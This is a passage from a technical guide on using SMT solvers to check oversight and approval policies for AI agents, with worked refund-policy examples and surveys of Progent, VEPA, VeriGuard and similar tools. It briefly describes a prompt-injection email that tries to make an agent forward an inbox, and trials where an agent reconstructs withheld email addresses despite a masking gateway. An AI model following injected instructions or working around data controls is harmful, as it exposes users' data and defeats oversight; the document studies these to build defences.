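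Huang and colleagues also show how a monotone evaluator can become useless. In a stricter variant, each protection is only as strong as the weakest control connected with it, which keeps the evaluator monotone because it only takes minimums. But in all five projects tested, this variant rated all 54 techniques as maximally feasible, and setting eight controls to the highest score changed nothing. Under the normal rules, the same improvement raised the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility from 2 to 9 in one project. Huang and colleagues suggest treating an evaluator as too strict if, for example, it puts more than 90% of techniques at the top level in most projects of a test set. The shop could similarly count how many of its recorded actions reach each oversight level.

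### Policies that are monotone by construction

The template suggests a way to write autonomy policies that need no search for pairs. Suppose each guard is upward closed, meaning that if it holds for an action, it also holds for every action with higher stakes. "Above $1,000" is upward closed and "at most $1,000" isn't. If the strictest matching rule wins, the policy is then monotone: every rule that matches an action also matches all actions above it, so the highest matching level can't fall. The repaired refund rules look like this in that form:

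```python
floors = [                               # strictest first
    (And(pay, amount > 10000), 3),
    (And(pay, flagged, amount >= 500), 2),
    (And(pay, amount > 5000), 2),
    (And(pay, Not(vip), amount > 1000), 2),
    (And(pay, Not(vip), amount > 100), 1),
]
solve(domain, pay, first_match(floors, 0) != new_level)   # no solution
```

The last line proves that the two versions give the same level to every refund with an amount. The new version has no rule that says "VIP refunds run at once". Instead, two of the floors don't apply to VIPs, which is harder to read but prevents an exception from cancelling a stricter rule by accident. To check a new floor, one needs only a small query about that floor's guard, much as the earthquake model needed one per tree:

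```python
def upward_closed(guard):
    solve(x(domain), y(domain), by_fields, x(guard), Not(y(guard)))
```

If it prints "no solution", the guard is upward closed and the new floor can't introduce a drop.

Taking the strictest level is not enough without such guards. Suppose the shop keeps its original nine rules, lets the strictest match win, and raises rule 6 to level 3. Then a $1,500 refund on a flagged account needs two approvals. A $3,000 refund on the same account exceeds rule 6's upper limit, so it needs only the one approval that rule 5 requires.

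This mistake is easy to make because designs that take the strictest result often claim a different property, also called monotonicity. Pathak and Jain prove that adding policies never weakens enforcement, since adding another answer can't make the strictest one more lenient. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, design a series of checks in which each stage can restrict the decisions of earlier stages but never relax them. They note that the guarantee covers sequential checks, and they leave parallel checks and partial failures to future work. Both results compare two sets of rules on the same action, whereas escalation monotonicity compares two actions under the same set of rules.

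In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) distinguish how decisions change as a policy grows from how they change as a request gains information. They call a language safe if leaving facts out of a request never grants access that the full request would not get. This matches the definition of escalation monotonicity, except that it orders requests by how much information they contain instead of by their stakes. The repaired policy violates this safety property because a VIP's $3,000 refund runs at once if the fraud data is missing, but waits for a person if the data arrives and shows a flag.

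The guarantee about adding rules also depends on the default. Each of Pathak and Jain's policies returns an answer for every event, so a new policy can only add its answer to existing ones. In the shop, a tool that no rule mentions gets level 2 by default. If a new rule gives that tool level 0, it is the only rule that matches, so the tool's oversight drops even if the strictest match wins.

Under first-match evaluation, a new rule at the top can weaken a policy much further and still pass the monotonicity check. If the shop puts "VIP refunds run at once" above the repaired rules, a VIP's $50,000 refund falls from level 3 to level 0. All VIP refunds now have the same level, so `find_drop` still prints "no solution" for both `by_amount` and `by_fields`. The minimum-oversight rule for refunds above $10,000 catches the change.

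## Running the checks on every policy change

Under first-match evaluation, every rule affects the ones below it, so editing one line can change the oversight of actions that the line doesn't mention. The checks have to run again whenever someone edits the rules, connects a tool or updates the policy engine. Many software teams can run them in the continuous integration service they already use, which tests each proposed change and stops the release if a test fails.

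The table lists the checks in order. A finding in the middle column requires a policy change, but one in the last column can stand if someone who knows the policy accepts it.

| Check | Blocks the release | Needs only a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain assumptions | no input satisfies them all | a changed assumption |
| 2. Dead rules | a guard contradicts itself, or a shadowed rule is stricter than the level its actions receive | other shadowed rules, new redundant rules, new overlaps between rules with different levels |
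| 3. Gaps | some action gets no decision, or an unlisted action reaches a default below level 2 | a new kind of action reaches a default that requires approval |
| 4. Minimum-oversight rules | any violation | a changed minimum |
| 5. Escalation monotonicity | any drop outside the named exemptions | a new exemption or a changed stakes order |
| 6. Comparison with the old version | a change described as a clean-up alters an outcome | some action gets less oversight |

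The domain check runs first because contradictory assumptions make the later results meaningless. Every guard would seem to contradict itself, and no search could find a violation. The dead-rule check runs before the minimum-oversight check because a dead rule often explains why an action gets too little oversight. In the shop's original policy, for example, refunds above $10,000 got too little oversight because rule 7 was dead. The comparison runs last so that reviewers read only about versions that could go live. At every step, an "unknown" result from the solver blocks the release.

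For a shadowed rule at position `i`, the query `possible(guards[i], level < rules[i][1])` determines whether a safeguard is missing. The last column includes changes to the assumptions, minimums, exemptions and stakes order because these determine what counts as passing. Someone whose edit fails a minimum could otherwise delete the minimum in the same change. Keeping all four in a separate file that different people are responsible for makes this harder.

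### Comparing the new version with the old

The first five checks examine one version at a time, and they can all let through an edit that removes oversight by accident. In the repaired policy, VIP refunds up to $5,000 run at once unless the account is flagged and the refund is $500 or more. Suppose the shop now wants VIP refunds above $100 to leave a log entry, as other customers' refunds do. The author replaces `amount <= 5000` in the VIP rule with `amount > 100` and raises the rule's level from 0 to 1:

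```python
edited = repaired[:3] + [(And(pay, vip, amount > 100), 1)] + repaired[4:]
old = first_match(repaired, default)
new = first_match(edited, default)

possible(new < old)      # True: some action gets less oversight
possible(new > old)      # True: some action gets more
```

The two answers together determine how the versions relate:

| Some action gets less oversight | Some action gets more oversight | The new version is |
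|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| no | yes | strictly narrower |
| yes | no | strictly wider |
| yes | yes | mixed |

Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova, Amazon's system for cloud permissions, returns one of the same four results for each pair of policies. They call a mixed pair "incomparable".

The author of the VIP edit would probably have described it as a tightening, since the rule's level went up, but the result is mixed. A short loop lists the levels between which actions move:

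```python
for a in range(4):
    for b in range(4):
        if a != b and possible(old == a, new == b):
            print(a, "to", b)        # prints "0 to 1" and "2 to 1"
```

The move from 0 to 1 is the intended one. The move from 2 to 1 affects VIP refunds of $5,001 to $10,000 on unflagged accounts, which used to wait for a person and now run with a log entry. The old condition also set the rule's upper limit, which the edit removed. None of the first five checks blocks this version. They report only a new overlap, because the VIP rule now also matches refunds above $10,000. A reviewer could easily dismiss the overlap because the stricter rule still comes first. If the guard is `And(pay, vip, amount > 100, amount <= 5000)`, the first query finds nothing and the new version is strictly narrower.

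An equivalent version needs no further review, which makes the comparison useful for tidying old rules. A narrower version can't let the agent do more without approval, but it may send approvers many more requests. For a wider or mixed version, someone should approve every listed move that lowers oversight.

The old and new policies have to use the same variables and domain. If the change connects a tool for issuing vouchers, that tool needs its own value in the list of actions. The comparison then shows whether the new policy treats vouchers more leniently than the old default did. If the change adds a domain assumption, the comparison should run without it, since the assumption might exclude actions that lost oversight.

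A simpler numeric comparison can't replace these queries, because it can rank a policy as stricter even when that policy permits actions that the other one blocks. Microsoft's draft specification for Agent OS defines when one runtime policy is stricter than another by comparing seven numeric limits, the number of blocked text patterns and whether a person has to approve tool calls. Suppose the old policy blocks arguments that contain `delete`, and the new one blocks `truncate` and `drop table` instead. If everything else is equal, the new policy counts as stricter because it has two patterns, although it lets `delete` through. The definition also omits the list of permitted tools, so a policy that permits every tool and times out after 299 seconds counts as stricter than one that permits a single read-only tool and times out after 300. Counting rules or changed lines has the same weakness,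 because none of these numbers depends on which actions the policy permits.

### Progent: automatic narrowing, approved expansion

Some agents revise their own policy while they work, too often for a person to read every change. In Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, a language model writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent gets new information. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to a tool with certain arguments. If both kinds of rule match a call, the forbidding rule applies, and if no rule matches, the call is blocked.

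Before an update takes effect, Z3 searches, tool by tool, for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. With *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the condition for an automatic update from *P* to *P*′ is

> *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If Z3 finds no call that the new policy allows and the old one blocked, the update is a narrowing and applies at once. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, including one that removes some permissions and adds others. Conditions in Progent can contain regular expressions, and if Z3 returned "unknown" for one of them, the update would also have to count as an expansion.

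In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. These turn out to be summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. Reading messages and posting to Slack need new permissions, so this policy update is an expansion. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, `alice`, the model restricts posts to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the messages then contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction and proposes to allow `send_email`, Z3 classifies the update as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

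In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of updates were expansions. The other 94% counted as narrowings, including any that changed nothing. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with a setting that approves every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's classification therefore did not affect them, and they mostly measure how well the model (GPT-4o) writes policies. When the model wrote a policy at the start and never updated it, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The solver adds a guarantee that permissions never grow without approval, and gives the person a short list of updates to read.

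### VEPA: rules that learn without contradicting one another

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that keeps changing throughout a deployment. One language model converts each action into a record with eight parts, such as the actor, the data, the recipient and the tool. Each part takes its value from a fixed list, and a rule allows or refuses every record with certain values. After each round of actions, the system receives the correct decision for some of them (half, in most of the experiments), and a second model proposes edits that would fix the mistakes.

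A conventional program, without a language model, then checks the edited policy. It rejects any version in which two rules with opposite decisions can match the same record. For example, if one rule forbids sending confidential data outside the company and another allows any message from a manager, they conflict when a manager sends confidential data to an outsider. The check is simple because each rule only restricts fields to certain values, so two rules overlap exactly when every field has a value that both accept. The program returns the conflicting pair to the model, which can make up to 30 proposals per update. In a policy that passes, the order of the rules doesn't affect decisions, and every exception has to be part of a guard. The shop's original list would fail because it has six overlapping pairs that assign different levels.

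A rule that passes the check takes effect only if its median estimated error rate is 5% or lower. The system estimates this rate from the labelled actions that the rule matches. With no prior evidence either way, reaching the threshold takes 13 supporting examples if none contradicts the rule, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. The threshold is lenient because, under the system's own statistical model, there can be up to a 50% chance that an active rule's true error rate exceeds 5%. The examples that prompted a rule also count in its favour, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge makes the estimate optimistic.

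The tests of VEPA used recorded agent actions from three safety and security benchmarks. Scores are F1, averaged over allowed and refused actions, where 1 is perfect. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA scored about 0.86 on the actions its active rules covered, while the best system that keeps its lessons as written notes scored 0.80 on the same actions. When each benchmark ran separately, active rules covered 80% to 89% of actions by the end. Another test scored all actions and counted any without a matching rule as an error. In that test, removing the conflict check lowered the score by 0.13, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

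An edit that introduces no conflicts can still break earlier decisions. Of the actions that every tested system had judged correctly before adapting, VEPA later got 3.8% wrong, compared with 8.5% for the written-notes system. VEPA measures such regressions on stored examples and weighs them against the mistakes an edit repairs, so it can accept an edit that breaks a few old decisions. It can also adopt a rule that allows something new without asking anyone, which Progent's approval step is meant to prevent. The two methods would combine well, since an edit that passes the conflict check but widens the policy could still wait for a person's approval. The guarantee also covers only what happens after the first language model has filled in the record. If that model records an outside recipient as a colleague, a conflict-free policy will still make the wrong decision.

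### Merged policies

A company may combine a central policy with rules that each department adds. Both parts can pass their own checks and still produce a merged policy in which a central denial no longer works. In the draft for Agent OS, a higher-priority rule with a new name can override a denial, and there are two other ways to lose one. The setting `inherit: false` in a subfolder's file removes all policies above it. The default action comes from the most specific file, and is "allow" if that file doesn't state one. Read literally, the draft therefore lets a subfolder change a central default of "deny" to "allow" by adding a file with one harmless rule.

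After every merge, the solver should therefore prove again that each inherited denial still covers the actions it used to decide. In the code below, `central` is the central policy, `central_fires` holds its firing conditions and `merged` is the level under the merged rules, with 4 for "blocked":

```python
for i, (guard, value) in enumerate(central):
    if value == 4 and possible(central_fires[i], merged < 4):
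        print("central denial", i + 1, "has lost some of its actions")
```

The query uses firing conditions instead of guards because the central policy may place a deliberate exception before the denial, and that exception should keep working. A central default that blocks unlisted actions needs the same query with its own firing condition. Any hit blocks the release. Replacing `merged < 4` with the negation of the rule's firing condition in the merged list checks whether the same rule still makes the decision. If another denial has taken over, a hit on this second query needs only a review, because the action is still blocked, though the log will give a different reason.

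A company can also avoid the problem by design. Progent can apply a fixed general policy first and consult the task's policy only if no general rule matches, so a call that the general policy forbids stays forbidden. The task's policy can still allow a call that no general rule matches, so this procedure doesn't support Shi and colleagues' claim that the combination allows only calls that the general policy allows by itself.

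Analysing the parts separately can't replace a proof about the merged policy. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user in one Amazon account who wants to read files in another. The files' policy grants access to the user's whole account but doesn't name the user, and the user's own policy allows them to read the files. Analysed alone, the files' policy seems to refuse this user, but Amazon's engine allows the request because the account can pass its access on to its members. An analysis that required both policies to name the user would wrongly report that no access is possible. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled step by step how the engine combines policies and tested the model against the engine itself. The unusual cases they found led Amazon to correct its documentation.

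### Google's verifier for CEL

Teams that write their rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL) can use an existing tool for many of these checks. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (18 August 2026) introduces a verifier that translates CEL expressions and policies for Z3. Google says the verifier is for checking policies that AI agents write or rewrite.

The verifier's equivalence check compares two expressions. In Google's example, a rule permits ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent shortens it:

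```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)      original
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443                     shortened
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), so the shortened rule requires production only for port 80. The verifier reports a violation and returns an input with `is_prod` false and port 443. The validity check determines whether an expression is true for every input. For `request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`, it returns port 81, the lowest port for which the expression is false.

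For whole policies, an author states an invariant in two parts. The `assume` block describes the inputs of interest, and the `assert` block states what must then hold. Google's example is a policy for admitting programs to a computing cluster, with first-match evaluation:

1. If the program is privileged and runs in production, admit it.
2. If the requester is an administrator or has approval, admit the program.
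3. Otherwise, refuse.

The invariant is that the policy refuses any request from someone who has no approval and is not an administrator. The verifier searches for a counterexample and returns a privileged production program from a requester who has no approval and belongs to no groups, which the first rule admits. Deleting that rule fixes this. Adding "and the requester is an administrator or has approval" to it would have the same effect, but the second rule would then make it redundant.

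CEL also lets developers add their own functions, whose results Z3 can't compute. For example, a rule might call `is_trusted(vendor)`, which looks the vendor up in a database. If the solver allows the function to return any result, a proof still holds because it covers every possible result. But a counterexample may depend on a result that the real function would never return, so the verifier labels such a case "Inconclusive". Google claims that, as a result, every reported violation is real and reproducible.

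The announcement includes no independent test of that claim, which also depends on the verifier translating CEL correctly. The claim covers only false alarms, so the verifier could still miss violations. For some nested data, it examines structures only up to a depth the user sets. Google presents "Inconclusive" as a way to keep doubtful cases from stopping a release. This is convenient for minor checks, but if the invariant is a minimum-oversight rule, the release should wait until someone has described the function to the solver or removed it from the rule.

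### When the solver can't decide

Solvers fail to answer for two different reasons. For some kinds of formula, no program can give the right answer in every case. Other kinds are decidable, which means that a method exists that always finishes with the right answer, but it may take longer than anyone will wait. The features that a policy uses determine which applies:

| Feature in the rules | Decidable? |
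|---|---|
| true-or-false fields, fixed lists, whole numbers that rules compare, add or multiply by constants | yes |
| numbers with a fixed count of bits | yes, but multiplication can be very slow |
| wildcards and regular expressions | yes, but some cases take very long |
| equations between strings, combined with their lengths | an open question |
| products of two unknown whole numbers | no |
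| "for every" and "there is" over collections of any size | not in general |

All of the shop's rules fall in the first row, but a small change could move them out of it. Suppose the shop wants approval for refunds above a certain share of the purchase price, and both the price and the share vary. The guard `amount * 100 > price * share` then multiplies two unknowns, which makes the arithmetic non-linear. If the share can take only five values, five queries, each with a constant share, avoid the problem. Switching to fixed-size numbers makes the problem decidable but doesn't necessarily help. *Schwarz* (2026), a work on program verification by AI agents, notes that a simple fact about an integer product then becomes a statement about individual bits and overflow, which often has little structure the solver can use. Its remedy is to advise the agent on which formulation suits which theory.

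Lists make proofs difficult because rules about them often refer to every item. An email rule might require approval unless every recipient works for the company. To prove something about emails with any number of recipients, a solver has to choose which recipients to consider, and it may keep trying new ones indefinitely. A bounded check avoids this by considering only lists up to a fixed length. If the limit is five, the proof covers emails with up to five recipients but no more. It becomes a full proof if the enforcement point rejects longer lists, or if the solver can show that longer ones never occur. Program verifiers use the second approach for loops, asserting that a loop ends within the bound. Certora's *Prover Release Notes* (2024) report that the tool's built-in sanity rule was extended to check such automatically generated loop assertions too.

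Amazon's experience with Zelkova suggests how often a decidable problem becomes too slow to solve. The wildcards in Amazon's policy language make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. But Backes and colleagues found that 99% of a million randomly chosen policy questions took less than 160 milliseconds, including the translation. Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day in 2018. If the sample was typical, ten million questions would include about 100,000 that took 160 milliseconds or longer. Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. It returns "unknown" if none finishes in time or if the policy contains something it can't translate.

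The same paper gives a strong reason not to count "unknown" as a pass. One of the three solvers is Amazon's own extension of Z3 for text patterns. It was never the fastest in a million checks with an unsatisfiable formula, but it was the fastest in 525 of a million checks with a satisfiable one, often because the other two would never have finished. When the formula describes a violation, "satisfiable" means that the violation exists. Without the extra solver, some of those 525 checks would have ended as "unknown", and a system that treated "unknown" as a pass would have approved policies with real faults.

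The function `possible` stops with an error for this reason. It also needs a time limit, because a hard query could otherwise run forever. The line `s.set("timeout", 10000)` sets the limit to ten seconds. If the solver returns "unknown", one can allow more time, try a second solver or rewrite the formula. If none of these works, it is usually best to simplify the rule, for instance by replacing a pattern for tool names with a list of the names.

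### Vacuous proofs

A definite answer can be worthless too. A proof is vacuous if no possible input meets the property's condition, so that nothing could have violated it. Suppose the shop's payment tool once rejected refunds above $1,000, and somebody added that limit to the domain. The shop has since raised the tool's limit to $50,000, but the assumption is still there:

```python
stale = And(amount >= 0, amount <= 1000)

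solve(stale)                                      # finds an amount
solve(stale, pay, amount > 10000, level < 3)      # no solution
solve(stale, pay, amount > 10000, level > 0)      # no solution
```

The second query "proves" that every refund above $10,000 needs two approvals, and the third "proves" that every such refund runs at once. Both use the original policy, in which these refunds need one approval. The assumptions contradict the property's condition but not one another, so the first query succeeds and the first step of the release procedure doesn't catch the problem. The query `solve(stale, pay, amount > 10000)` does catch it, because it has no solution.

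Every conditional property therefore needs a check that its condition can occur:

```python
for name, condition, least in minimums:
    if not possible(condition):
        print(name, "describes no possible action")
    elif possible(condition, new < least):
        print(name, "can get too little oversight")
```

The `assume` block of a CEL invariant needs the same check, since contradictory assumptions would make any assertion hold. For monotonicity, the solver should find two different actions related by the stakes order, because every action is related to itself. One suitable query is `solve(x(domain), y(domain), by_amount, x(amount) < y(amount))`.

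The search for dead rules can also expose the stale assumption, because under that assumption it wrongly reports that the rule for refunds above $10,000 contradicts itself. A broader precaution is to break the policy on purpose in a test copy. For example, if the minimum-oversight check still passes after someone deletes that rule, it isn't testing minimum oversight.

### Records to keep

For each released version, an organisation should keep enough evidence for someone else to repeat the checks:

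- a cryptographic hash of the policy file, which is a short code that changes if any character of the file does;
- the domain assumptions, stakes order, minimums and exemptions in force at the time;
- the versions of the translator and the policy engine;
- every query in the exact form the solver received, which Z3 exports with `s.to_smt2()`;
- the solver's name, version and settings, including the time limit;
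- every answer, with its counterexample if there was one, and how the team resolved each "unknown";
- the comparison with the previous version, and who accepted each finding that needed a reviewer.

Saving the exact queries lets the team rerun them after a solver update and find out whether a quick answer has become an "unknown" before they need the next release. An auditor can also run a different solver on the same formulas to guard against a bug in the first. The hash connects the proof to the rules in use. The enforcement point can compute it when it loads a policy and refuse any file that has no passing record.

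## Checking that the rules say what the organisation meant

A policy can pass all six checks and still not be the one the organisation wanted, because the checks compare the rules with other formulas that somebody also had to choose, such as the minimums and the stakes order. The organisation has usually written down what it wants only in a handbook, in ordinary sentences. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) calls policies in natural language "inherently ambiguous" and hard to analyse for correctness or completeness.

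### One sentence, two policies

Suppose the shop's handbook says "Large refunds need a manager's approval". The shop has already clarified that large means more than $1,000, that a second approval is needed only above $10,000, and that VIPs with unflagged accounts are exempt up to $5,000. The repaired policy meets these requirements as long as the level 2 approver is a manager. But nobody has asked what counts as the size of a refund.

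Amira Haddad, an ordinary customer, returns a camera that cost $1,400. She paid $600 by card and $800 with a gift voucher, so the agent proposes a single refund of $600 to her card and $800 in store credit. If the payment tool has a separate field for store credit, the handbook's sentence has two translations:

```python
credit = Int("credit")                   # dollars repaid as store credit
by_card  = first_match(repaired, default)
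by_total = substitute(by_card, (amount, amount + credit))

solve(domain, credit >= 0, pay, by_card < 2, by_total >= 2)  # finds a refund
```

Under `by_card`, only the $600 counts, and the refund runs with a log entry. Under `by_total`, the refund is $1,400 and waits for a manager.

Both versions pass every check. Neither has a dead rule or a gap, because `by_total` has the same guards with a sum in place of the amount. In both, the oversight level never falls when either part of the refund grows. Both also satisfy the four minimums, since these refer to `amount` and adding store credit to it cannot lower the level.

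A finance director who worries about cash leaving the company would probably choose `by_card`, while a fraud team that has seen thieves resell store credit would choose `by_total`. The solver found the difference only because someone wrote both versions. Normally one person writes one version, so the solver has nothing to compare it with and gives no warning.

### Translating an airline's policy

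Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translated a whole policy document into constraints for Z3. The document has 1,242 words and belongs to the airline in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Their first three methods failed in different ways:

| Method | Result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
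| A language model writes the formulas directly | code that often didn't run | syntax errors, undefined symbols, incomplete rules |
| The model also receives Z3's error messages and tries again | 50 to 60 lines that ran | many essential constraints missing |
| AWS's Automated Reasoning tool | about 600 lines, covering some 95% of the policy according to a language model | rules that allowed too much |

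A syntax error stops the program, so somebody fixes it. The faults in the last row are harder to notice. One of them concerned cancellations within 24 hours of booking. The translation stated that a recent booking implies permission to cancel, and it stated nothing about older bookings:

```python
hours, may_cancel = Int("hours"), Bool("may_cancel")
loose = Implies(hours <= 24, may_cancel)
tight = may_cancel == (hours <= 24)

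solve(loose, hours == 72, may_cancel)    # finds values
solve(tight, hours == 72, may_cancel)    # no solution
```

Most readers of "you may cancel within 24 hours" supply the word "only" themselves, but a formula has to contain it. (If there are other grounds for cancelling, the right-hand side of `tight` has to list them all.)

The mistake matters more because of how this system uses the solver. For each proposed call, it adds the facts of the call to the encoded policy, asserts that the call is permitted, and lets it through if Z3 returns "satisfiable". Each forgotten constraint therefore makes the gate more permissive, and a variable without a value can take whichever value permits the call. A stricter gate would let a call through only if the policy implies that it is permitted. For this cancellation, that means checking that `solve(loose, hours == 72, Not(may_cancel))` has no solution.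 It has one, so the stricter gate would block the cancellation even with the loose rule. But if the policy contains only prohibitions, this gate blocks nearly everything.

For their final version, Winston and colleagues gave AWS's tool extra instructions and then reviewed and repaired its output by hand. They tested it on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4o extracting the facts from each conversation. With the gate, the share of invalid calls among those that changed something fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. It completed a slightly larger share of tasks, and its results varied less between runs.

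Z3 established whether each call was compatible with the encoded policy, so the remaining 29% don't contradict its answers. Some of these calls may have passed because the encoding was still too loose, or because GPT-4o misread the conversation. Winston and colleagues don't separate the causes. They found some of the loose rules by running the same benchmark, so new customer requests might expose more. They conclude that completeness needs manual review.

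*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) also found, in a small experiment, that omitted rules mattered more than the choice of engine. It tested one security policy on 20 scenarios, separately using a logic program, hand-written checks and a language model. All three classified every scenario correctly when the rules were complete, but results became substantially worse without the rules about tools' effects and combinations of tools.

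### Proofs against a generated specification

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove properties of the code that applies a policy. A language model turns a security request in plain English into a Python function that allows or refuses an action. From the same request, it also writes a contract, which consists of conditions that hold before the function runs and conditions that its result must satisfy. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove

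> {*Pre*} *p* {*Post*}

which means that if *Pre* holds when the function *p* starts, *p* finishes and *Post* holds afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the contract and tries again.

The specification in this proof is the contract. If the model treats the size of a refund as the amount paid to the card, it will probably write both the function and the contract that way. Nagini would then prove the function correct, and Amira Haddad's refund would still run without a manager. VeriGuard looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. When no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading and records it as an assumption. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the user's manual check of the contract.

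Miculicich and colleagues' experiments with VeriGuard provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself. When they added the system's components one at a time, attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification. In tests with four models on the ASB benchmark, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. But a simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action against the same request, also stopped every attack. VeriGuard let the agents complete more tasks, for example 63% against 40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, its task completion ranged from zero, when any violation ended the task, to 63%, when the system stopped only the offending tool call and the agent could make a new plan.

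Two further tests checked whether the functions made the right decisions. On access rules for hospital databases, every decision was right. On rules for web tasks, the rules permitted about 9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked with GPT-4o. Either the functions and contracts contained the same misreading of the rules, or the language model that fills in the functions' arguments made mistakes.

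*interwhen* (2026) takes a similar approach using the proof language Lean. A language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a program and a proof that the program is consistent with the specification. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a model to turn policies into workflows, and warns that the workflows may reproduce errors in the original policy or add restrictions that the policy doesn't support. Even a perfect translation would copy the policy's errors, so policy owners have to review the result.

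### Searching for disagreement between two translations

*MANTRA* generates two translations of the same passage from a manual and compares them using Z3. GPT-5.4 writes a task for an agent, along with checks on the agent's tool calls. In a separate step, it writes a model of the tools, including the conditions for using each one. Z3 then searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but breaks one of those conditions. Later it searches for a sequence that the model of the tools permits but exactly one check rejects.

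In one example, the agent has to send an employee a monitor from stock. The checks required it to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, in any order. Z3 returned a sequence that assigned the worker first. The model of the tools ruled this out, so comparing it with the checks showed that a check on the order was missing. "Assign a worker after checking the inventory" can also be written in two ways in MANTRA's language. The operator `after` is satisfied if the agent never assigns anyone, while `follows` requires both calls.

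When Z3 finds a conflict, a language model decides which side to repair, and the search runs again, for up to five rounds. Of 703 test cases generated from six manuals, 297 passed. MANTRA's developers inspected the 297 but not the other 406, and removed 12 for technical reasons, such as a check that required an exact piece of text. In the cases they inspected, they found none in which the checks and the model of the tools contained the same invented rule.

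For the cases that passed, Z3 found no sequence of up to 16 calls that satisfied the checks while breaking a condition in the model of the tools. The same language model wrote both the checks and the specification. The inspection is encouraging about invented rules, which a reviewer can find by comparing each rule with the manual. It is harder to notice when both texts interpret an ambiguous word in the same unintended way, because the manual supports that reading.

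### What static analysis can establish

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about this limit in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They describe a gateway that applies Cedar policies to an agent's tool calls and edits what the tools return, for example by removing or masking fields. The owner of a data source sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and the rules for a particular agent can only narrow them. The paper proves that this narrowing works under stated conditions, including that the maximum permissions accurately express what the owner intended.

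Static analysis, which examines the rules without running them, can find structural faults such as conflicts and dead rules, but only if the analyser has a correct description of the data types. The published prototype lacks one. According to Millstone and colleagues, the analysis can't determine whether a valid policy captures the organisation's intent, whether a text pattern catches every secret, or what an agent can infer from the data it still sees.

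Cedar's analysis does not cover the instructions for editing responses, because they are not part of Cedar's logic. It would therefore report two policies as equivalent if they allow exactly the same calls but remove different fields from the responses. A cruder analysis could flag every response that might expose a field, but it would raise false alarms. To prove that one policy exposes no more than another, someone would first have to model the editing formally, which Millstone and colleagues leave to future work.

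Their experiments include a rule that worked as written but missed its apparent purpose. In 4 of 1,065 trials with the gateway in place, the agent's final answer contained an exact email address that the gateway had withheld. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, the agent filtered records by the hidden addresses and learned about them from the number of matches. The rule succeeded in all of these trials if the policy's owner meant "remove this field from the response", but it failed if the owner meant "the agent must not reveal anyone's address".

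### Boundary cases for the policy owner

Few policy owners can judge a formula, but they can judge a refund. The solver can find the refunds most worth asking about, which are those where one more dollar changes the oversight level:

```python
facts = [amount, vip, flagged]
next_dollar = substitute(by_card, (amount, amount + 1))
s = Solver()
s.add(domain, pay, next_dollar != by_card)
while s.check() == sat:
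    m = s.model()
    case = [m.eval(f, model_completion=True) for f in facts]
    print(case)
    s.add(Or([f != c for f, c in zip(facts, case)]))
assert s.check() == unsat                # and not "unknown"
```

Each pass through the loop prints one boundary and then excludes it from the search. For the repaired policy, there are ten:

| Customer | Last amount before the level rises |
|---|---|
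| Ordinary | $100 (0 to 1), $1,000 (1 to 2), $10,000 (2 to 3) |
| VIP | $5,000 (0 to 2), $10,000 (2 to 3) |
| Flagged ordinary | $100 (0 to 1), $499 (1 to 2), $10,000 (2 to 3) |
| Flagged VIP | $499 (0 to 2), $10,000 (2 to 3) |

The refunds on both sides of each boundary make 20 cases. The owner should choose a level for each before seeing the level the policy assigns, since it is easy to agree with an answer one has already seen.

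If the owner's answers match the policy and the owner never wants less oversight for a larger refund, these 20 answers also determine the level the owner wants for every other refund. For example, an owner who wants level 1 for an ordinary customer's refunds of $101 and $1,000 must want level 1 for everything in between. An owner who wants level 0 at $100 must want it for smaller amounts, and one who wants level 3 just above $10,000 must want it for larger amounts, because level 3 is the highest.

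Boundary cases let the owner check only the facts that the formula contains. No guard in `by_card` reads store credit, so no boundary case mentions it. The owner would see a refund of $1,000 and agree that it needs only a log entry, without learning that another $800 could leave as store credit. The cases should therefore show every field of the tool call, and the owner should also see pairs that differ only in a field the rules don't use. For example, `by_card` assigns the same level to a $600 card refund with or without an additional $800 in store credit. Asking the owner whether the two should have the same level would have exposed the ambiguity. The cases still can't include a fact that the payment tool doesn't record.

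### Independent invariants and second translations

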